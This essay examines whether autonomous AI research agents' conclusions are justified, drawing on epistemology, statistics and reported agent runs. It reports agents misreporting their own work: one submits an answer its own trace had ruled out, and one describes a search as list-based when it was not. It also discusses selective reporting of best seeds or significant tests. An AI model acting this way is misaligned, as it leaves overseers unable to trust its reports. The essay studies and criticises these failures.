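# Autonomous AI research agents: can they justify their own conclusions?

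## What a research agent does and what a revised belief is

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reports its findings with little or no human help. Current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue any text they are given. They also write code and operate other software by generating text. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, divide an agent's work into three repeating phases: forming a hypothesis, designing and carrying out an experiment, and analysing the result to refine the hypothesis. Most of this happens on computers, with simulations and data sets, though some agents also operate laboratory instruments.

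A research agent produces a conclusion, usually with an account of how it got there. One can be accurate without the other. An agent may guess correctly and describe the guess as the result of careful testing, or it may test carefully, describe the testing accurately, and still be wrong. When checking the conclusion directly is impractical, people have to rely on the account. They then need to know which beliefs the agent changed along the way, what changed them, and whether the account is accurate about both.

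### One run, step by step

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, gave agents access to the measured spectra of unknown compounds and asked them to determine each compound's molecular structure. One tool returned a proton NMR spectrum, in which each group of hydrogen atoms appears as a signal. The signal's position, in parts per million (ppm), depends on the atoms' surroundings, and its size depends on how many atoms are in the group. Another tool simulated the spectrum of a proposed structure.

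In one run the agent hypothesized that the compound was the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid and called the simulator to test this. An isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups, so the simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm. The measured spectrum had a signal for three hydrogens at 1.43 ppm. The agent compared the two and wrote: "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then called a tool that computes a molecular formula. In its next message it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, saying that simulations are approximations and can have errors.

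That is a poor reason. A simulator can easily misplace a signal by a few hundredths of a ppm, but the six hydrogens come from the proposed structure, and an inaccurate simulation would not change their number to three. The agent also listed a quartet at 5.05 ppm as key evidence for its answer. A single neighbouring methyl group produces a quartet, so this signal is also evidence against the isopropyl group.

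One run cannot show how often agents do this, and its model dates from September 2025, but it does show the parts of an agent at work. The *base model* is the trained language model, here Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which receives and produces text. The *scaffold* (some papers call it the "harness") is the software around the model. It sends the model the task and a description of the tools, runs the tool call it finds in the reply, appends the result to the history, and sends the whole history back for the next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out, which in these experiments was 20 to 40 model calls per task. The *trace* is the full log of written reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

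Ríos-García and colleagues write the state of a run at step *t* as *s*ₜ = (*P*, *h*ₜ), where *P* is the task prompt and *h*ₜ is the history so far. The agent chooses its next action only from that text, because the base model does not change during a run. The agent has no separate record of its beliefs, such as "isopropyl ester: 30 per cent", unless a designer adds one. Whatever belief it has about the ester lies in how the base model is disposed to continue the text. When a history outgrew the model's limit, the scaffold in these experiments cut the earlier messages, other than the model's own, to 100 characters, so a long table of measurements could lose nearly all its numbers while the model's remarks about it stayed whole.

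Not every trace contains reasons. The study used two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes out a thought before each action. The other scaffold handles tool calls in a fixed format and does not prompt the model for thoughts. Ríos-García and colleagues used only the ReAct traces to analyse reasoning.

### A program with readable rules

One of the first AI programs to do science also worked out molecular structures from spectra. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem for studying how hypotheses arise from data, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records how heavy they are and how many there are of each. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe the program's method as plan, generate and test. A planner uses the spectrum to rule classes of structure in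 or out. A generator then lists every structure the constraints still allow, each exactly once. Finally, a tester predicts a spectrum for each structure and compares it with the real one.

Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, reproduce a run of the program's July 1968 version on the compound 3-octanone. Its formula, C₈H₁₆O, fits 698 chemically stable structures without rings. Under one of the planner's rules, a methyl ketone should give, among other things, a high peak (an intensity of at least 11 out of 100) at mass 58. The spectrum had an intensity of 2 there, so the program put the methyl ketone group on a list named BADLIST, and the generator then built no structures containing it. The rule for ethyl ketones required high peaks at masses 57, 71, 72 and 99. The spectrum had intensities of 80, 36, 44 and 31, so the ethyl ketone group went on GOODLIST and every candidate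 had to include it. Three structures remained, with the correct one at the top.

A reader can redo each of these steps by hand. Lindsay and colleagues stress that the program discarded a hypothesis only for the reasons stated in its constraints, so the reason on the printout was the actual reason for discarding it.

None of this made the reasons good. Buchanan and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees that the correct structure survives the pruning, and that many choices in the part that predicted spectra came from "simplicity, elegance, deference to the intuitions of professionals, or out of ignorance". But because the rules were readable, people could find the one at fault. When a test run failed, chemists studied the output and compared it with their own way of deciding, and the team then modified the program.

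An agent built on a language model has no such list. Its ways of handling evidence come from training and are stored in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as rules. The agent does write down its reasoning, which is useful, but that reasoning is more text from the same process that produces the answer, and nothing in the agent's design makes the answer depend on it. An entry on DENDRAL's BADLIST removed a candidate, but in the ester run the agent chose the ester even though its trace included a sentence ruling it out. The newer systems do have a far greater range. DENDRAL's rules covered certain classes of organic molecule, while Ríos-García and colleagues could use the same base model for spectra, resistor networks, synthesis routes and a live atomic force microscope.

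### Workflows, scores and explanations

An agent's beliefs matter more in some jobs than in others. Some jobs consist of carrying out a known workflow. In one task from the same study, the agent had to simulate molten silica and report how fast its atoms diffuse, to within 20 per cent of a target value. An agent can fail at this in many ways, but these are failures of execution, and comparing its result with the target value reveals them.

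In other jobs, the agent tries to raise a score. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, give as examples automated machine learning, where software searches for the best-performing model, and systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and ranks them. The score is both the goal and the way to check the result. If it measures the right thing, a program that scores higher is better, whatever reasoning led to it.

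Explaining why something happens is different, because the agent has to work out something hidden. Ríos-García and colleagues had agents infer the layout of a resistor network from the resistance between pairs of points, and identify the metal ions in a solution when each test used up some of a limited sample. Early results fit many hypotheses, so the agent has to pick tests that tell them apart and reject the hypotheses that fail. Unlike a benchmark, an open research question has no answer key, so much of the support for an answer comes from how well the agent revised its beliefs.

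It is easy to move from reporting a result to explaining it without noticing. Suppose an agent raises the accuracy of an image classifier and writes that a new component caused the improvement. The score supports the claim that accuracy rose, but the explanation needs at least one more experiment, in which the agent removes the component and measures accuracy again.

Agents also differ in how much of the job they do alone. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses the next action within that stage itself. This definition covers both a program that only generates ideas and one that goes from idea to manuscript. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that increases as human involvement falls, and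 distinguishes it from generality, the range of fields in which one agent can work. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, describe a scale from single-task assistants to "machine scientists", and expect problem framing, critical judgement and accountability to stay with people.

A high rank on such a scale doesn't indicate better checking. Ding and colleagues found nine systems in their sample that ran in a closed loop. In seven, the loop amounted to mechanical re-runs, and in another, the developers claimed validation without an outside check. The only one with an externally validated test in its loop predates language-model agents. These counts are rough because the coders agreed less about autonomy than about released files. When nobody observes the agent between steps, an outsider has only the trace and the report to explain why it changed course.

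### Belief and Bayes' rule

Takagi even describes research itself as the revision of beliefs. A researcher adopts a proposition, looks for justification that tends to lead to the truth, and becomes more or less confident in the proposition. For an agent, it is enough to define a belief as the probability it gives a hypothesis, whether by stating a number or through its actions. This definition leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does. It also allows an agent's statements to disagree with its actions, as they did over the ester.

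Probability theory has a rule for how such a belief should respond to a result. Take an agent that has trained a model and got a suspiciously high test score. Its hypothesis *H* is that copies of the test questions in the training data explain the score, and it gives this a probability of 0.35. It removes the copies it can find, trains again, and the score stays where it was. Call this result *E*. If *H* is true, the result is unlikely but possible, since the search may have missed some copies: say 0.2. If *H* is false, the score ought to stay put, apart from the random variation between training runs: say 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

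P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

= (0.2 × 0.35) / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.65) = 0.07 / 0.46 ≈ 0.15

The agent should go from 0.35 to about 0.15. It should not drop the hypothesis altogether.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Multiplying the prior odds, 0.35 to 0.65 or about 0.54, by one third gives new odds of about 0.18, which is again a probability of 0.15. If the ratio is 1, the result should not change the probability, however much work it took to get. A second result with the same ratio would bring the probability down to about 0.06, but only if it is independent of the first, which a repeat of the same faulty search for copies would not be.

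Bayes' rule does not supply the probabilities that go into it, so an agent has some latitude in choosing them. When the agent in the ester run blamed the simulator, it was in effect claiming that the mismatch was quite probable even if the ester was right, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1. Scientists often argue this way, and sometimes the instrument really is at fault. Whether the argument is legitimate depends on the chemistry, which in this case counted against it.

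### Three questions about a revision

An agent's handling of a belief raises three questions, and the answers can differ:

- Did the belief change when it should have?
- Did the evidence cause the change?
- Does the agent's report say so truthfully?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how the belief should change. In the example, a fall to 0.15 is right, a fall to 0.30 is too small, and a rise is a mistake. Even when nobody can quantify the likelihoods, a judge can often tell which way the belief should have moved.

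It is harder to establish why an agent changed its belief, because even a correct change may have been caused by something other than the new result. If an agent drops the hypothesis about copied questions right after the second training run, it may have responded to the score. It may also have dropped the hypothesis because it was near its step limit, or because it picked up a hint in the prompt that the user doubted the idea. To find out, researchers can rerun the agent from the same point with a different result and see whether it still drops the hypothesis.

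A *faithful report* names what actually produced the conclusion or the change, whether or not the revision was a good one. In another run from Ríos-García and colleagues, the agent, again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, requested possible structures for the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking at the list and could see several candidates. It then did a side calculation and simulated a structure of its own choosing, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has two carbon atoms too few to be on the list. It went on to guess more structures, one at a time. Someone who read only the agent's sentences would have thought the search was based on the list.

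The reason DENDRAL printed for excluding the methyl ketones was also the actual cause, because the entry on BADLIST was what removed them. The trace of the ester run shows only that the agent should have given up its hypothesis and did not. Doubt about the simulator may have led the agent back to the ester, or the model may have produced that doubt to justify an answer it was going to give anyway. Both explanations fit the log equally well, and only an experiment that changes something and runs the agent again could distinguish them.

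## Philosophical arguments: when the reasoning behind a result matters

After more than 25,000 agent runs, Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that the scientific knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". They argue that a conclusion is justified only if the process behind it is sound, and that the agents' process is unsound because they often ignored evidence they had gathered. Traces can show whether agents ignore evidence, but whether this undermines their conclusions is a question in epistemology, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

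### Reliable processes

Reliabilism is the best-known defence of the idea that process matters. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines a man who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Since a mathematical truth could not have been false, his belief could not have been wrong, but it still isn't justified. Goldman argues that the belief has the wrong kind of cause. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalization produce a lot of false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

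Reasoning needs a slightly different rule, because even flawless reasoning can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false. Goldman requires reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when its inputs are true. He also requires the inputs to be justified. An agent can therefore run a flawless statistical analysis and still reach an unjustified conclusion if a careless earlier step corrupted the data.

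A believer doesn't have to be able to state the justification for a belief. If someone learned a fact from compelling evidence and has since forgotten the evidence, Goldman counts the belief as justified even though the person couldn't defend it. By the same reasoning, an agent that gave a useless account of its work could still have justified conclusions, as long as its way of working was reliable.

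Goldman describes a case in which a reliable process does not justify a belief. Jones has genuine memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that these memories are a product of amnesia, but he ignores what they say and goes on believing. Memory is a reliable process and the memories are real, yet Goldman judges Jones unjustified because he had evidence against his belief and failed to use it. Goldman means evidence that a person already has, and does not require everyone to collect more. The agent in the ester run had the mismatched signal in its history, so it would have failed this condition even if the compound had turned out to be the ester.

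Reliabilism also faces a difficulty that Goldman raised and others later pressed as the "generality problem". Reliability is a property of a type of process, but any particular run belongs to many types, which may differ in reliability. In a trial by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, an AI agent's success varied with both the subject and the base model. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how the agency built the agent, called Albert, and placed it in five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five invented rules. None of them hold on Earth, so Albert could not recall them and had to experiment with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. With GPT-5.5 as its base model, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal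 rules, but no more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules.

Estimates of Albert's reliability would differ a good deal depending on whether they covered the agent as a whole, the agent with a given model, or the agent with that model in chemistry. Someone who wants to use Albert on a new problem in cell biology has no obvious way to choose between these estimates.

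ARIA's score also doesn't measure reliability in Goldman's sense. The agency ran each model three times per world, kept the best run, and did not penalize wrong rules. An agent that submitted five correct rules along with twenty false ones would get full marks, although only a fifth of its conclusions would be true. Keeping the best run also raises the score of an erratic agent. If a single run finds every rule 30 per cent of the time, the best of three will do so about 66 per cent of the time. The trial is good evidence that agents can discover rules by experiment and that newer models discover more of them, but users can't infer from it how far to trust the next rule an agent submits.

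### Access to the reasons

According to the main rival to reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the thinker has access to whatever supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* reproduces the standard example, from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could. His power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because Norman has no reason, from his own point of view, to think it true. A language model would be in a similar position if it named the right compound because training happened to give it accurate dispositions, but could cite no evidence for its answer.

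Some reliabilists answer with cases where intuition supports their view. In one by Amia Srinivasan, a young woman called Nour comes home from dinner convinced that her host is racist, but she cannot say why. He is racist, and she picked up subtle cues without noticing. Srinivasan says that Nour knows he is racist, and many people would agree. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and research agents provide no new grounds for settling it.

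A reader deciding whether to accept an agent's conclusion needs reasons too, and for that decision the reader's point of view matters more than the agent's. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a computation epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. He was writing about computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone could follow, but the description also fits language models. An opaque process can still be reliable, but nobody can establish that by reading through its steps. Someone has to build a track record by comparing its answers with answers known in some other way.

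A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) shows why the words "some other way" matter here. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, although she has no prior reason to trust it. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she infers that the gauge is reliable. This inference is plainly bad, because she has only ever checked the tank by looking at the gauge. On one diagnosis, the fault is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge.

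An agent that rereads its own report and counts its approval as confirmation is doing something similar. It isn't quite as badly off as Roxanne, because a second reading can find an arithmetic error or a number in the text that doesn't match the table. But if the base model gets the purpose of a control experiment wrong, it is likely to make the same mistake when reviewing the report.

### Where an idea came from and how it was tested

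The discussion so far assumes that the process behind a conclusion matters, which many philosophers of science would deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton thought that arriving at a claim by a proper method also established it, whereas Christiaan Huygens thought that one establishes a claim by comparing its consequences with observation. As Huygens's approach spread in the nineteenth century, many people came to accept that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms that philosophers still use, the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification".

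*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists still accept the structure because later evidence supports it. Mo concludes that nobody has to interpret a model's internal workings before accepting what it discovers. In one collaboration on knot theory, a branch of mathematics, neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, and human mathematicians then proved theorems. The networks' opacity made no difference once there was a proof.

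This objection defeats the first premise as it stands. Something else can later justify a conclusion that a poor process first produced. Ríos-García and colleagues deny only that the process that generated the conclusion justifies it, which is compatible with this. Goldman also allows for it by separating two uses of "justified". When we say whether a belief that someone holds is justified, its causes matter. But we can also say that a person in a certain position would be justified in believing something, whether or not they do. Nelson's belief is unjustified, but a reader who has worked through a proof of the same theorem may believe it with full justification. The same could be true of an agent and the people who read its paper.

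Not everything an agent does before it submits its paper counts as discovery. Philosophers do not usually read the distinction between discovery and justification as a division between earlier and later stages of research. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, reports the suggestion that the distinction's main use is to separate describing what scientists do from evaluating it. Where an agent got its hypothesis is a fact about discovery, but which experiments it ran, which results it left out, and whether it looked at the test data before choosing a model are facts about the evidence, even if they all happened before the writing began.

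*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) likewise rejects having AI make the discoveries and researchers justify them afterwards, partly because of the pace at which AI produces results. Mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts came out.

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Reichenbach that the origin of a theory is irrelevant, and held that only testing matters. No number of favourable observations proves a general law, but one reproducible observation can refute it. A theory gains standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it, though even then Popper would not have called it justified. On this view, an agent can make any guess, however wild, provided that a failed prediction counts against it.

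Deborah Mayo has tried to define more exactly what makes an attempt serious. In Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A test's severity depends on how the researcher ran it, including what they would have done with an unfavourable result. If they would have discarded that result and tried again, passing the test gives the claim much less support. So even someone who doesn't care where an idea came from has to know something about how it was tested to judge the evidence for it.

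### Twenty tests and one result

The effect of trying again is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent tests 20 hypotheses, all of them false in the sense that there is no effect to find (statisticians say that all 20 null hypotheses are true). It uses the usual 5 per cent significance level, so each test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a positive result by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 come out negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, and

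P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The agent then writes up the one positive result. Every number in the paper is correct, and rerunning the analysis on the same data gives the same answer. But a reader who sees only that test will think the chance of a false alarm was 5 per cent, when the whole search had a 64 per cent chance of producing a positive result.

Likelihood ratios show how much evidence is lost. If a test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent false positive rate, a positive result for one hypothesis chosen in advance is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't. When the agent searches 20 hypotheses, the chance of at least one positive result is about 92 per cent if exactly one of the effects is real and 64 per cent if none is. The ratio is only about 1.4, so learning that the agent found "something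 significant" is very weak evidence that any of the effects is real.

The remedy is to report every test the agent ran. A reader who knows that one test out of 20 was positive can see that chance alone would produce this result on average. The agent could also require stronger evidence from each test by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 20, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. This brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5 per cent, but makes the agent miss more real effects.

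People have long searched like this, but each attempt takes them effort. Mo imagines an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight. If none of them helped, a 5 per cent test would still flag about 500. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents register every hypothesis in a public repository before running any simulation or automated experiment. This is tedious for a person but takes an agent only one extra call in its pipeline. Outsiders could then count the hypotheses, but someone would still have to do so and correct the results for the number tested. An agent that ran unregistered trial experiments first would defeat the purpose.

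### Criticism by other people

Human scientists also tend to look for confirmation and to tell a tidier story afterwards than the one that happened. Bisht and colleagues point out that journals favour conclusions over process, so the published record omits the abandoned ideas and the undocumented adjustments that made an experiment work. An experienced researcher may distrust a curve because it has the wrong shape without being able to say what is wrong with it. If an after-the-fact account were enough to disqualify a conclusion, we would have to reject much of human science.

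A natural response is that scientific communities justify conclusions, rather than individual scientists. The philosopher Helen Longino, for instance, argues that science gets its objectivity from communities whose members criticize one another's work. Other laboratories repeat the experiment, referees object, rivals look for mistakes, and the results that survive are worth believing even if everyone involved was biased. On this view, agents pose no special problem, because their papers can be scrutinized in the same way as everyone else's.

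The reply is that much of this system doesn't apply to agents. Mo gives three reasons for accepting a colleague's explanation even though nobody can look inside the colleague's head: people who give bad explanations lose their reputation, the community can exclude those who cheat, and others can ask follow-up questions. An agent has no reputation or career to lose. People can question it, but its answers may have little to do with how it reached the result.

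This reply is stronger against trusting an agent's explanations than against trusting its results, because a replication works the same way whoever wrote the original paper. A person with a reputation at stake also usually publishes the agent's work. Mo wants that person to remain accountable, but they can vouch only for what they have been able to check. The human institutions also work slowly and incompletely. Mo cites the 2015 finding that only 36 per cent of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, even though those papers had been peer reviewed.

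Bisht and colleagues doubt that a community of agents could criticize itself instead. To test how much models' ideas differ, they took 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and asked 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to propose new hypotheses extending each paper, ten times per model. They then converted the answers to numerical vectors and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64 for the materials papers and 0.69 for biology, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for repeated answers from one model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models, rather than all ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

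The result should worry anyone who plans to get a second opinion from another company's model. But it is about the hypotheses models propose, and two models with similar hypotheses might still catch different mistakes. The experiment also compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a dozen human scientists would have proposed more varied hypotheses from the same papers.

Bisht and colleagues use the experiment to help argue that present agents are useful collaborators but unsuited to autonomous work in the natural sciences. They name four obstacles. AI steers research towards problems that are easy to measure. The published literature lacks tacit laboratory knowledge and records of failure. Training on human preferences pulls models towards consensus. And most benchmarks score single answers, with no physical experiment feeding back into the model. Favouring easily measured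 problems and conventional hypotheses limits what agents discover, but an agent can still test a conventional hypothesis well. The lack of recorded failures and experimental feedback matters more for justification. A model that has read few accounts of abandoned hypotheses has had little chance to learn when to abandon one, and an agent that never receives physical results cannot learn from them that its hypothesis is wrong.

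Bisht and colleagues also argue that scale and better scaffolds alone will not remove these obstacles. This is the weakest part of their case. The similarity experiment tested 12 models at a single point in time, so it cannot show a trend, while ARIA reported a marked improvement in rule discovery over about six months, though only in simulated worlds and with generous scoring. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) starts from the expectation that people will develop AI scientists in any case, and argues for doing so within reformed institutions. Its division of work is fairly close to the one Bisht and colleagues propose, since it leaves human scientists to understand what a result means and why it matters.

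### Systems that check themselves

Looking at how research agents are built makes the complaint that they review their own work more precise. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of closure. A system has workflow closure if it can go from idea to experiment to paper to evaluation without human intervention, using feedback from its own evaluators. Scientific closure requires more: several competing objectives that are not combined into one number, validation independent of the producer, and a way for other researchers to contest, reuse and build on the output.

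Wang and colleagues examined the designs of 21 systems to see which of these each had replaced with an internal substitute. In 17, a single score decided what to keep. In 15, validation stayed inside the system, through self-review, related models or benchmark feedback. Nineteen ended with a score, a report or a paper-like document, and gave outsiders no permanent way to challenge or reuse it. The other systems made partial improvements, such as checking citations or having a different model review the work, but none fully solved any of the three problems.

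These counts describe how the systems are designed, and a system that validates itself may still reach correct conclusions. They also don't show how common these features are among all AI research tools, because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked systems built around closed loops. They separately discuss other kinds of systems, including Robin, which required laboratory assays before it treated a drug candidate as validated, and one that coupled proof writing to a proof checker. The problem therefore comes from one way of building agents rather than from autonomy itself.

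The counts make the line between internal and external checks look clearer than it is. Wang and colleagues classify validation as internal in AIDE, which uses benchmark scores to search for better programs. They classify ERA as externally constrained because what it keeps depends on execution, although it also searches over programs and scores them with metrics from public leaderboards. Running a program is an outside constraint of a kind, but both systems do it. It matters more whether the score measures the thing claimed, and whether the system could raise the score without achieving it.

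They also want outside validation to happen inside the loop, so that it determines what the system does next. This is good engineering advice, since an agent that learns early that a result is false will not build on it. But a result can be justified without validation inside the loop. If an independent laboratory repeats an experiment a year after the agent has stopped running, this supports the result as well as repeating it during the run would have.

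One objection is that different models could provide independence without any people. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce shared errors, but they argue that models trained on overlapping data and selected with the same benchmarks can have the same blind spots, so someone has to show that they are independent. Another objection is that human science also relies on proxies and imperfect review. They concede that much machine-learning research by people would fail their test of openness to outside criticism. But they see a difference in speed, because an agent can complete the whole research cycle before anyone else has seen the result, while human research passes through separate laboratories with different instruments and incentives.

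### How far a check can replace the process

What a reader needs to know about an agent's process depends on what other evidence is available. Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest among the available checks, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with a model's opinion last. A similar order applies to conclusions.

How a result was found matters least for formal proofs. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because, they note, these programs either accept a proof or return a detailed error within seconds. If an AI-generated proof passes, no one needs to know how the model found it, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Counterexamples are similar, and often simpler to check, because anyone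 can put in the values and do the calculation. A counterexample found after a million unreported failures is as good as one found on the first try, because the check has practically no chance of passing a false one.

Code that others can rerun is useful because it lets them check that a program produces the reported number, but it does not show that the number supports the claim. Suppose an agent trains the same model with 20 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and reports only the best result. Anyone who runs the released code with the released seed will reproduce that result exactly but learn nothing about the other 19. Running the code with new seeds would expose the selection. In Ding and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent of 24 systems came with code, and 38 per cent came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

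A noisy physical experiment can be checked independently by replicating it on new data. Replication corrects for an unreported search because the second laboratory tests one hypothesis chosen in advance, which brings the chance of a false positive back to 5 per cent. But Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to synthesize a material can take months and that people must then interpret the result. The materials system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and independent researchers had already made 736 of them by the time of publication. When nobody has replicated a conclusion, readers depend on the record of what the agent tried.

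A conclusion is hardest to separate from the reasoning that led to it when it is one of many possible explanations. Suppose a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions through a solid-state battery, conducts less well than a simulation predicted. The simulation may assume the wrong mechanism for how the ions move, boundaries between crystal grains may be adding resistance, or the shape of the sample may have distorted the measurement. Repeating the measurement will give the same low number and rule out none of these explanations. If the agent never ran an experiment that could distinguish between them, or ran one and ignored the result, there may be no other evidence for the explanation it chose.

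Some outside tests are still possible. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that when an agent proposes a rule or equation, success under the conditions it studied does not show that its reasoning will hold under others. If researchers have trustworthy data for new conditions, they can test the rule there, and a rule that merely fitted the original measurements may fail. But such tests check only the claims an agent makes, so they cannot reveal a discovery it missed. If the agent dismissed the low conductivity as noise and wrote about something else, its paper might pass every test, and only the trace would contain the measurement.

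## Discoveries made with agents

The strongest argument for research agents is what people have found with them. By late 2026, these discoveries include solutions to famous problems in mathematics and drug candidates that had the predicted effect in laboratory tests. Some of these results can be verified without any explanation from the agent, but others depend on one more than the announcements suggest.

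### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

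In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. In a number system like this, adding a number of size 1 moves a point by one unit, so a system with many numbers of size 1 produces many unit distances. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems and let the systems grow with the number of points. Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist but had not used them on this problem.

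According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Unlike a research agent, it did not run experiments, but it did choose its own approach. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the wording with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Alon, Bloom and their seven colleagues checked the argument and published a shorter and more general version. Bloom describes the original proof as completely valid.

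They could check it by following the steps, without knowing why the model had taken them. The construction needs an infinite tower of number systems, and the model used a tower based on the number 3, although towers based on 2 are a little simpler to work with. Alon and colleagues call the reason for this choice unclear, though one line of the model's written reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler type.

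The written reasoning is still interesting evidence about the model. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that most of it was an attempt to construct a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the one that worked. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said there may have been a lot of additional thought behind each written step. OpenAI released only an abridged version, which makes this harder for outsiders to assess.

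Some results are easier still to check. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is an explicit map, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

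Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. Faster algorithms exist, but according to ETH, they all need at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from smaller factors. This exponent divided by *n* tends to zero. However small *c* is, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough, so ETH is false.

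OpenAI also released a proof in Lean. In a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The formal theorem's bound is slightly weaker than the printed one but still low enough to refute ETH. Only the printed argument supports the sharper bound.

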